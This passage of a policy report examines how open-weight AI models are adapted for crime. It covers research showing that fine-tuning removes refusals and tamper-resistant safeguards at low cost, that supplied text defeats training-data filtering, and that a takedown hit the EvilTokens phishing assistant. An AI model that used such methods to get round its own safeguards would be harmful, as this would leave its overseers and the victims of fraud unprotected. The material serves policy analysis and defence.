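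Refusal training is harder to separate from the model because it changes the weights, but further fine-tuning can undo it. One reason is that safety fine-tuning mostly suppresses abilities without removing them, according to evidence cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally.

### Training that is meant to be hard to undo

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in released weights survives attempts to train it away. Researchers usually measure it by the number of fine-tuning steps the safeguard withstands. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change slightly.

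An early method, TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), trains a model against simulated attempts to remove a safeguard, adjusting the weights so that the attempts fail. Papers on such defences often reported that they withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In other researchers' tests, the best defences withstood only several hundred, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two outside teams found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

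The early claims were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measure of success. A team that tests its own defence may also overlook attacks the defence wasn't designed to stop. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, including TAR. They tried nine kinds of alteration on each model, with up to 40 settings for each kind.

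An alteration counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%, because a model that agrees to everything but can't reason is of little use to a criminal. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. After the most damaging alteration, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

This is a worst case, which is the right measure for published weights because only one person has to succeed. Many offenders would give up long before trying 40 settings, but anyone who succeeds can upload the altered model, and the redistributors described earlier will copy it for everyone else.

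Unlearning, which is meant to erase a topic from a finished model, has been no more durable. In a November 2025 update to their safety report, Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't output information it never learned, so O'Brien and colleagues tested how far it helps to remove dangerous texts from the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them filtered out texts related to biological weapons. The filter searched each document for telltale terms. The stricter version dropped every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

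The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On questions about dangerous biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still did much worse than the unfiltered one. Another defence, which the researchers had added after training, wore off quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

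O'Brien and colleagues' defence lasted for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier defences, but running that many steps isn't much work. It took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Assuming each processor rents for $3 an hour, the whole attempt would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

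They think the real obstacle is finding good training material. Their biology texts came from a project whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Good material is probably much easier to find for hacking, because security researchers constantly publish malware samples, working exploits and explanations of software flaws.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered the biology questions well once the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding the rival defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it himself, so the model adds less. This is less reassuring for hacking, because a model can use the passage to write and run a program.

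These were small models, less capable than others of their size, and the tests were multiple-choice. Newer work suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. This damaged the models' other abilities less than filtering out whole documents did. For the largest models, the filter slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting computing power 7,000-fold would have.

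The result is encouraging because developers worry most about the largest models. But the 7,000-fold figure describes the original training, not the effort an offender would need to put the knowledge back.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training to avoid extending what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores from Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

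| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 48 points with the cuts and would have raised it by 57 without them, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. An attacker would successfully exploit about eight of ten flaws instead of nine, and could do slightly better by downloading DeepSeek's model.

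The cut probably achieved so little because exploiting a software flaw takes much the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Bengio and colleagues describe this conflict more generally, noting that attackers can use the same strong coding skills that customers pay for.

Moonshot also made the cuts late in training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in the training that followed. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original data is probably still in the weights, so this was not a test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. The published scores also don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost points. Still, Moonshot published the score of the version it held back, so outsiders can see how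 little difference the cuts made.

### Image models and sexual abuse

The best evidence of filtering's effects outside a laboratory comes from image models. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures from the web, including pornography and some images of child abuse. For version 2, in November 2022, it filtered out adult content. Kamachee and colleagues counted the altered versions of each model generation that users had shared on Civitai.

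| Generation | Adult content in the training data | Altered versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions for each non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The drop from 37,075 sexual versions to 186 may be only partly due to filtering. Judging by the last column, users made roughly 76,000 non-sexual versions of the first generation and only about 930 of the second, so version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. Sexual versions fell by a factor of about 200 and the others by about 80. Filtering may have caused some of the general unpopularity too, since users complained online that version 2 was useless for sexual images, celebrities and the styles of particular artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or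 users' preferences may also have played a part.

The counts cover all sexual content, which the researchers treat as a rough guide to abuse, so they do not show that abuse itself fell. Users could keep using the first generation, and later Stable Diffusion XL. The main US hotline for child sexual exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Stability AI also seems to have resumed training on sexual images after the complaints, so a developer that filters its data may lose users to one that doesn't.

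A developer's claim that it filtered the training data isn't enough either. Alibaba reported that it had screened all the training data of its video model Wan 2.1 for sexual content, but didn't say how strict the screening was. Wan models still made up 62% of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of the site.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering is useful even while unfiltered models are available. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with few technical skills, and a small obstacle may stop them. The researchers compare this with online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated files. The comparison is convincing for teenagers who want fake nudes of classmates, but much less so for people who sell criminal chatbots for a living.

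### Why fraud is different

Filtering training data works best when a harm depends on precise facts from a few texts. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. They examined models that another team had trained on data with the toxic text removed, and found that these models were not consistently harder to alter by fine-tuning. Two teams had also found that some filtered models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise and refuse it.

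The harms that concern sellers and buyers of criminal language models differ in how much specialist knowledge they need:

| Harm | What the model contributes | Can a developer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Rare scientific facts | Probably, at least for a time |
| Exploits for software flaws | Programming skill and knowledge of flaws | Only in part |
| Fake nudes | Knowledge of what naked bodies look like | Largely, at the expense of lawful adult content |
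| Invoice fraud and romance scams | Fluent, friendly, businesslike writing | No |
| Harassment | Everyday language | No |

To make a model unable to write the fake supplier's email, a developer would have to remove from its training data every letter in which a company announces new bank details, as well as the polite business writing that surrounds such letters. The resulting model would be useless to honest suppliers. Romance scams are even harder to filter out, since most of the messages are small talk.

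A developer could remove texts that explain how scams work, such as scripts for gaining a victim's trust, from the training data. But a fraudster can paste such a script into the conversation, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the biology passages.

Harassers can also supply hateful text that was filtered out of a model's training data. The developer of HitlerGPT supplied Hitler's speeches and letters, so filtering the original model's training data would have made little difference.

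### Testing the worst version before release

If developers can't rely on refusals, they can test what happens when someone removes them. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They gave one version a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and they trained another on hacking exercises.

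OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the tests. The first was whether offenders could retrain the larger model to reach what OpenAI defines as a high level of danger. OpenAI concluded that they could not, even with its own advanced training methods. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below that level. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well.

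This procedure gives a more accurate picture of the risk than testing only the original model, since it doesn't depend on the refusals surviving. But it is rare. Kamachee and colleagues looked at reports on ten popular open video models and found none that mentioned testing a maliciously fine-tuned version. The procedure also depends on the developer's skill. Few developers can match OpenAI's training methods, so a weaker team might conclude that its model is safe because the team didn't know how to make it dangerous. Offenders' methods may also improve after the release, when it's too late to change the decision.

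OpenAI's tests covered biology, chemistry and hacking. A model could pass all of them and still write excellent scam letters.

### How to decide what to release

OpenAI's second question is an example of the marginal-risk argument, which judges a release by the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow. The argument is strongest for fraud. If a fraudster can already download ten models that write a convincing invoice email, an eleventh adds almost nothing, and withholding it would hurt only lawful users. Those users gain a lot from open models. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance cites lower AI costs across many industries. Outside researchers can also study published weights in ways that a hosted model doesn't allow.

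The weakness of the argument is that small additions accumulate. If each new open model gave attackers 5% more help than the best one before it, every release would pass as a minor change, but 15 releases would roughly double the help attackers get. OpenAI's first question guards against this because it sets a fixed limit that doesn't move when a competitor publishes something stronger. A developer needs both tests, at least for hacking and biology.

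Under staged access, a developer offers the model on its own servers, watches how people misuse it and fixes what it can before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Moonshot waited 12 days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and releasing its weights, which left little time to notice a pattern of misuse and retrain the model. A longer wait would help more, but careful offenders assume that companies read their conversations, so they may wait to misuse the model until they can run it themselves. Kamachee and colleagues add that staging is harder for small developers and academics, who may lack the money to host a model.

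Gated access, which gives the weights only to approved people, fails once one of them leaks a copy. Meta restricted its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later.

Mandatory testing would put the decision to release a model before an outsider while the weights are still private. Kimi K3 shows that governments can test a foreign model in time. Forkast reports that the American and British AI testing institutes published a preliminary assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. On a test of exploit development, K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous open model's 24%, but it did not gain full control of the program in any of 41 tasks, according to TechInformed. The best comparison models did so in about 20. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its estimate of K3's overall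 hacking ability rests on this one test.

The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights anyway, and neither government had the power to prevent the release. A law requiring tests would also need a rule about what happens when a model does badly. Otherwise, the tests are useful only as a warning to defenders.

A lab can also withhold its strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The best argument for this is that it gives defenders such as Firefox's developers a head start. That head start lasts only until open models catch up, and withholding new models doesn't prevent the fraud that older ones can already support.

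### Rules in the United States, the EU and China

The US government reviews some closed models before release but exempts American open models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the review follows from an executive order of June 2026. Companies whose closed models are among the best at hacking are supposed to submit them for testing. The review is voluntary, though executives said skipping it would be risky. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also report the exemption. As of October, the government had not published the review framework, and it was unclear exactly which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

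This exemption favors the wrong models if the aim is to prevent criminal use, because a lab can correct a closed model after its release but not an open one. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues for legal protection for American developers who publish weights, because Chinese models have become the usual choice for people who want to download and adapt a model.

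A stricter American law might also be unconstitutional, because the First Amendment protects speech and it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks lawmakers should build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Some states instead act after the harm. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image model used for deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Suing a company is much easier than finding everyone who has a copy of its model, but the law covers images and not text.

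The EU regulates the most powerful models whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a threshold. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice under the Act lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks to assess, but not ordinary fraud. The small models that people most often strip of refusals fall below the compute threshold.

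China is moving towards controlling the weights themselves. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Companies would have to register before exporting them. According to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the rules would ban the export of models trained on data the state classes as core and restrict those trained on data it classes as important. The account also said that most AI technology would stay free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already received permission to publish models openly. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

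The Chinese draft covers the transfer of weights but not hosted access, while the American review does the opposite. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps without restriction. But the Chinese draft seems mainly meant to protect data and technology, so a model that writes flawless scam letters could pass if its training data were unobjectionable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

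### What one country can achieve alone

10a Labs found that people who remove refusals already work with both Western and Chinese models. If Western governments banned open releases, these people could switch to new Chinese models and keep using the Western models already in circulation. If China imposed a ban instead, they would still have Western models. Neither ban would stop a fraudster whose current model already writes well enough.

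For hacking, where newer models still make a difference, Raschka's figures from early December 2026 give a rough idea of what a ban could achieve. The best American open model trailed the closed models by 84 days more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall. Attackers would still have had Kimi if the American open models had never been released, so their best option would have been just as good. If no Chinese models had been released, attackers would have lost at most 84 days, though that could be enough time for defenders to install the fixes for a wave of newly discovered flaws.

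The calculation assumes that the remaining developers would carry on as before, but they might release more once a competitor was gone, or learn less without its published work.

A joint restriction would do more, because the gap between open and closed models would keep widening if every country with leading developers stopped the open release of models above a certain level of hacking skill. These countries would need a shared test, and the assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that governments could test each other's models. The agreement could exempt smaller, less dangerous models, which would spare most lawful users, but criminals could still use those models to write fake invoices.

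## What takedowns, arrests and lawsuits have achieved

An arrest affects one seller and his customers, whereas rules on releasing weights affect everyone who uses a model. Since 2023, police and companies have shut down several services that sold AI for crime or used it to help criminal customers. There have still been few prosecutions, and no conviction for selling a criminal language model has become public.

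### How WormGPT's author lost his anonymity

The original WormGPT closed without an arrest. On 8 August 2023 Krebs on Security (2023), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, identified its main developer as a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. Krebs needed no police powers to find him. A Hack Forums feature links a member's account to earlier ones, and the seller's first nickname led Krebs to a TikTok account and then to an Instagram account under a real name. The programmer told Krebs that other coders had done most of the work and that about 200 customers had paid.

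He had already begun to describe WormGPT differently. His first advertisement offered help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". By the end of July, WormGPT's Telegram channel described the product as uncensored but not criminal, and he told Krebs that it now blocked requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects. But in the same weeks he assured a forum member that malware written by WormGPT would get past most antivirus programs.

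WormGPT closed on the day the article appeared. Rapid7 attributes the closure to pressure from both the police and the press, but no charges have become public. Publicity alone may have been enough, because the programmer said he wanted a lawful career in security and the payments that Lin and colleagues traced were small. Press exposure is less of a threat to sellers who stay anonymous or live where the police won't act.

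The original WormGPT service has stayed closed for more than three years. An alternative, Evil-GPT, went on sale within a day of the closure, and other sellers soon began using the WormGPT name.

### The lawsuit against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over stolen access to AI models. They were members of a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. The group collected Microsoft customers' keys from public sources and used them to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, some members wrote the software, and others adapted it and sold access, often at several price levels. The group's customers used it to make thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

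Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains why a court in Virginia could act against people in other countries. The companies that manage all .org and .net web addresses are based there, and the group used both kinds. A court can order them to hand over an address no matter where its owner lives. This doesn't work for a Telegram bot or an address that a foreign company manages.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members tried to guess who the unnamed defendants were. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. One email described a rival's relay service with more than 3,500 users. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

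Microsoft also identified two suspects in the United States but withheld their names. It dropped its claims against one of them, in Illinois, so that the lawsuit wouldn't complicate a possible criminal case. At the time, it was preparing to refer the matter to police in several countries. Microsoft's later summary of the case, in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions the seized addresses but no arrests.

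The quarrels among members show that the lawsuit frightened people. Microsoft treats them as proof of deterrence, but it has published no count of stolen keys or abusive images before and after the suit. Some of the defendants' relay software also worked with other companies' models, and copies were in public code repositories, so anyone with newly stolen keys could have started again. Criminals were still trading stolen access to AI in 2026.

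### Arrests and seizures in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to an arrest for selling a criminal language model came in London in September 2026, when two people were arrested over EvilTokens, a phishing service with a built-in AI assistant. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. The service tricked victims into entering a short login code that the attacker had requested, which gave the attacker access to their email without a password. The assistant then searched the mailbox for invoices, identified who could authorise payments and suggested whom to impersonate, doing in minutes what used to take criminals days or weeks.

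EvilTokens opened in February 2026, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes. Microsoft reported the service to London's Metropolitan Police in August and obtained a US court order to take it down. Microsoft seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 web addresses. The service drew on several companies' models, and OpenAI helped with the takedown. Police arrested two men and released them on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft thinks other people may also have supported the service.

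It's too early to say whether EvilTokens will return after the September takedown. It had at least one affiliate, ARToken, which Cisco Talos researchers had identified by July, according to SC Media's *New phishing-as-a-service platform ARToken offers advanced BEC capabilities* (2026). ARToken sent fake invoice enquiries to accounts staff and could change the rules that sort a victim's mail. It's unclear whether ARToken survived the takedown.

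Most of the other recent actions targeted fraud services that used AI only in part or not at all. RaccoonO365 sold phishing kits and had begun to offer an AI feature. RedVDS rented out cheap virtual computers, which criminals used with AI tools to pick targets and write messages. Tycoon 2FA sold fake login pages that could get past a second login step.

| Service | Action | What closed | What followed |
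|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | Exposure by Krebs, August 2023 | The original service | Evil-GPT the next day, then many products with the old name |
| Storm-2139 | Lawsuit, December 2024 | A central website | Members blamed one another; no reported arrests |
| RaccoonO365 | Seizure, September 2025 | 338 web addresses | Arrests in Nigeria in December |
| RedVDS | Seizure, January 2026 | Over 95% of its infrastructure | Operators of some other services closed or went private |
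| Tycoon 2FA | Seizure, March 2026 | 330 web addresses | Phishing linked to it fell by 92% |
| EvilTokens | Seizure and arrests, September 2026 | 50 websites and 150 other addresses | Two suspects on bail |

The figure for Tycoon 2FA comes from Microsoft (2026), which compared the period from April to June with the average before the takedown. It is the strongest result in the table, but it counts only phishing linked to that service. If a customer moved to a rival's kit and sent just as many emails, Tycoon's figure would fall even though the number of victims stayed the same.

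A takedown can also fail quickly. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a phishing service called Outsider produced 700 new pages after Google led an operation against it.

Police have arrested a few other people who sold AI-assisted tools. Hackread's *Police Bust GXC Team, One of the Most Active Cybercrime Networks* describes a group that sold copies of bank websites, phone malware and an AI tool that phoned victims to get their security codes. *School dropout built AI scam network, arrested* (Singh, 2026) describes a man in India accused of using AI to build fake banking apps and renting them to fraudsters for 15,000 rupees a month. Police say the apps led to 54,094 fraudulent transactions worth about 644 million rupees (roughly $7 million). The investigation began in May 2026, when a victim phoned a national helpline, and police had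 arrested him by late July.

Convictions take much longer. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 web addresses from ONNX, a phishing service that didn't sell AI. An Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. If the EvilTokens case takes as long, a verdict would come in late 2027.

### When selling a tool is a crime

A seller can break the law without attacking anyone. The main international rule is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. It requires member countries to outlaw making, selling or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting communications, or interfering with data or systems, if the person intends someone to use them for one of these crimes. The article exempts tools for authorised security testing.

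Fraud is in a different part of the treaty, so Article 6 doesn't cover a chatbot that only writes scam letters. The article does cover passwords and access codes, and countries may not opt out of the ban on selling them, though they may opt out of much of the rest. The treaty therefore fits a reseller of stolen logins better than the seller of an altered model, who can argue that the model's primary purpose is something else.

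Britain has separate offences for hacking tools and fraud tools, and both laws count programs and data as "articles".

| British offence | What it forbids | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, supplying or offering an article for hacking | Intends that use or, for a supplier, believes it likely | 2 years |
| Fraud Act, section 6 | Possessing an article for use in fraud | Intends someone to use it in fraud | 5 years |
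| Fraud Act, section 7 | Making, supplying or offering an article for fraud | Knows that its design is for fraud, or intends that use | 10 years |

The Metropolitan Police arrested the EvilTokens suspects on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud, an offence under section 7. A British seller who promises phishing letters therefore risks a sentence five times as long as one who promises only hacking tools. Section 6 can also apply to the buyer, even before he has defrauded anyone.

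The United States has no general federal offence of making hacking software, but prosecutors can charge a seller with conspiracy or with aiding his customers' crimes. Federal law also forbids trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, and trafficking in tools that bypass technical protection for copyrighted works. Microsoft's complaint against Storm-2139 relied on the main computer crime law and on copyright, trademark and racketeering law. Microsoft could bring these claims because the group had used Microsoft's computers. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the company that made the model would find it much harder to show that he had broken into anything.

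Newer offences deal with AI tools for making sexual images of children. In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for this purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison. Because the offence covers possession, it can apply to someone who runs such a model on their own computer and never shares an image. It also avoids most arguments about lawful uses, because a model adapted to produce child abuse images has none. The offence doesn't cover text models, which can have lawful uses even if they also write scam letters.

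### What the seller's own words prove

Most cases involving general tools depend on intent, and sellers often supply the evidence themselves. The first advertisement for WormGPT, posted on a forum known for selling malware, promised help with crime, which is clear evidence of its purpose. A tool's features can also be evidence. EvilTokens had ready-made prompts for finding wire transfers and choosing whom to impersonate, and it would be hard to explain why an honest customer needed them.

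Sellers use labels such as "ethical hacking AI" to weaken that evidence. Security testers need programs that attack computers, so a seller who advertises to them, forbids illegal use and bans customers who admit to a crime has a plausible defence. WormGPT's author tried something similar when he deleted his original advertisement and began selling the product as a private alternative to ChatGPT.

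Labelling a product as lawful helps a seller less if his behaviour contradicts the label. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, a supplier can be guilty if he believes customers are likely to use the product for hacking, whatever his terms of service say. Guidance for British prosecutors asks whether a tool is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. A seller's private messages can be decisive evidence. The American developer of LuminosityLink, a program for controlling other people's computers, sold it for about $40 to more than 6,000 customers and called it a tool for system administrators. He later admitted knowing that many customers used it to break into computers, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

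The same reasoning protects most people who publish uncensored models. Someone who removes a model's refusals has adapted it to answer more questions, not primarily to commit crime. Unless they also promote it for hacking or fraud, a prosecutor would have little evidence of intent. Prosecutors can therefore charge sellers who advertise openly, but they can do much less about the free models that could replace what those sellers offer.

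Sellers who deliver nothing are guilty of at least ordinary fraud, but they are fairly safe because a victim who reported them would have to tell the police what he was trying to buy.

### Forums, Telegram, web hosts and payments

Police can cut a seller off from his customers without finding him, because he depends on other people for places to advertise and run the product and for a way to collect money.

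Closing a forum removes many sellers at once, but forums tend to come back. The Record notes that criminals have repeatedly revived BreachForums, where two of the later WormGPT products went on sale, after police took down earlier versions. Police sometimes act against a forum as part of a larger case. In an operation on 10 June 2026 against a cryptocurrency laundering service, they arrested two alleged administrators in Georgia, took over the crime forum Dark2Web and had the network's Telegram accounts blocked, according to FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US deposit insurer.

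Telegram matters more for AI products, since it can host the advertisement, the shop and the chatbot. EvilTokens and RaccoonO365 both sold their services there, and RaccoonO365's group had more than 850 members, according to Microsoft. A banned seller loses his audience, but rivals can pick it up. In May 2025 Telegram banned thousands of accounts linked to Haowang Guarantee, a huge Chinese-language marketplace for scammers and money launderers, and Haowang announced that it was closing. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that much of the trade soon moved to Tudou Guarantee, a competitor also on Telegram.

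App stores have power over Telegram itself. In August 2026 Apple briefly removed the app from its store, saying it had found child sexual abuse material (Centers, 2026, *The latest cybercrime turns security systems against you*). The threat of removal may get Telegram to act quickly against the worst content. But it is a crude way to deal with a few sellers of chatbots, because removal cuts off new users from an app that more than one billion people use.

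Sellers keep several channels as backups, so closing just one achieves little, as Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon argued in the talk that Muncaster covered. If a seller has four channels and defenders have an independent 80% chance of closing each one, they will close all four only 41% of the time.

Kaiser therefore wants model providers, payment companies, web hosts and defenders to act together. Her argument also suggests targeting the backend, wallet and person behind a product, which are usually the same even if the seller advertises in four places. When Google closed the accounts behind Xanthorox, it didn't matter how many places the seller was advertising in. For a self-hosted product, the company that rents out the server is in the equivalent position to Google.

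Web hosts and similar companies have cooperated when someone brought them a court order or good evidence. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, helped take down RaccoonO365 and EvilTokens. ThreatDown also found links to Cloudflare on the criminal AI storefronts it mapped. Such companies can act against these sellers, at least until the sellers move to a host that ignores complaints.

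Payments are harder to block because most of these sellers already take cryptocurrency. The remaining place to intervene is the exchanges where sellers turn it into ordinary money. Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, reports that the exchange Coinbase took part in the EvilTokens investigation. An exchange that checks its customers' identities may be able to link a wallet to a name, which is more useful to police than freezing one payment.

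Making payment less convenient can also put off customers. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, studied leaked records from three services that attack websites for a fee. About 2% of registered users paid at a service that took only Bitcoin, compared with 15% and 23% at two that had accepted PayPal. The services differed in other ways, and Bitcoin is easier to use now. But only about 5% of registered users became customers at the Russian AI service whose code leaked in 2026, so many people curious about these products may be easy to discourage.

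Police can also go after the suppliers of stolen or fake accounts. Microsoft reports that seizing the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, cut fraudulent sign-ups by around 60%. In May 2025 Microsoft helped seize about 2,300 web addresses used by the infostealer Lumma, and in June 2026 it acted against two more malware families, including the infostealer StealC. Such operations could reduce the supply of stolen AI sessions without anyone having to find the reseller. However, Lumma's operators kept trying to rebuild, and Microsoft says its work against them continues.

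### What happened to DDoS-for-hire

Nobody has measured how much crime fell after a criminal chatbot closed. The nearest comparison is with DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. They resemble criminal chatbots in that a subscription costs a few tens of dollars a month, many customers are beginners, and sellers have often described the product as a "stress testing" tool. Researchers can count many of the attacks because booters often bounce the traffic off other people's computers, some of which are decoys that record it.

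*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell briefly after a single booter was closed, and for longer after broader actions. In October 2016 Hack Forums, where WormGPT later went on sale, closed the section where booters advertised, without police involvement, and attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks.

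*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied the larger operations that began in December 2022. About half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave did, typically within two days. But the new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, so sellers with a backup didn't necessarily keep their customers. This weakens Kaiser's argument somewhat.

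| Action against booters | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Significant | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 sites and prosecutors charge three men, December 2018 | About a third | At least 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 sites, December 2022 | 20–40% | Six weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 sites, May 2023 | Minimal | – |

These reductions are real but small over a whole year. If attacks would otherwise have been steady, a one-third fall for ten weeks amounts to about 6% fewer attacks that year, and a fall of 20% to 40% for six weeks amounts to between 2% and 5% fewer. Police would need eight or nine operations like the one in 2022 to keep attacks down all year, and the weak result in 2023 suggests that repeated operations don't reliably have the same effect.

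Some of the benefit doesn't show up in the attack counts. Vu and colleagues found that users came to see booters as less safe and that some operators left the business. Microsoft (2026) similarly argues that sustained pressure from its own operations changes the market, and that losing one service can disrupt others that depend on it. Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* reports that operators of some other services shut down or retreated to closed channels. Moving to closed channels makes a service harder for beginners to find, though also harder for investigators to watch.

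Buyers who have lost money on a few closed services may also become less willing to pay in advance, which would make it harder to start a new one. A customer who joined EvilTokens in August had probably spent about $2,000 by the time it closed. Someone who paid $220 for lifetime access to WormGPT 4 would lose that access if it closed. If Ciancaglini and Sancho are right that a few established sellers now dominate, each closure also removes a larger share of the supply than it did in 2023.

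### Why the comparison is too hopeful

A person who loses access to a booter needs another one, because a home internet connection can't produce enough traffic to knock out most websites. But even if a takedown closed every seller of criminal chatbots, their customers could still download an uncensored model for free or jailbreak ChatGPT. The booter figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on what the same effort would achieve against criminal AI.

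A fraudster can also keep using the letters and scripts a chatbot has already written for him, whereas a booter customer needs the service for every attack. A fraudster with 20 good templates may not notice for months that the seller has gone.

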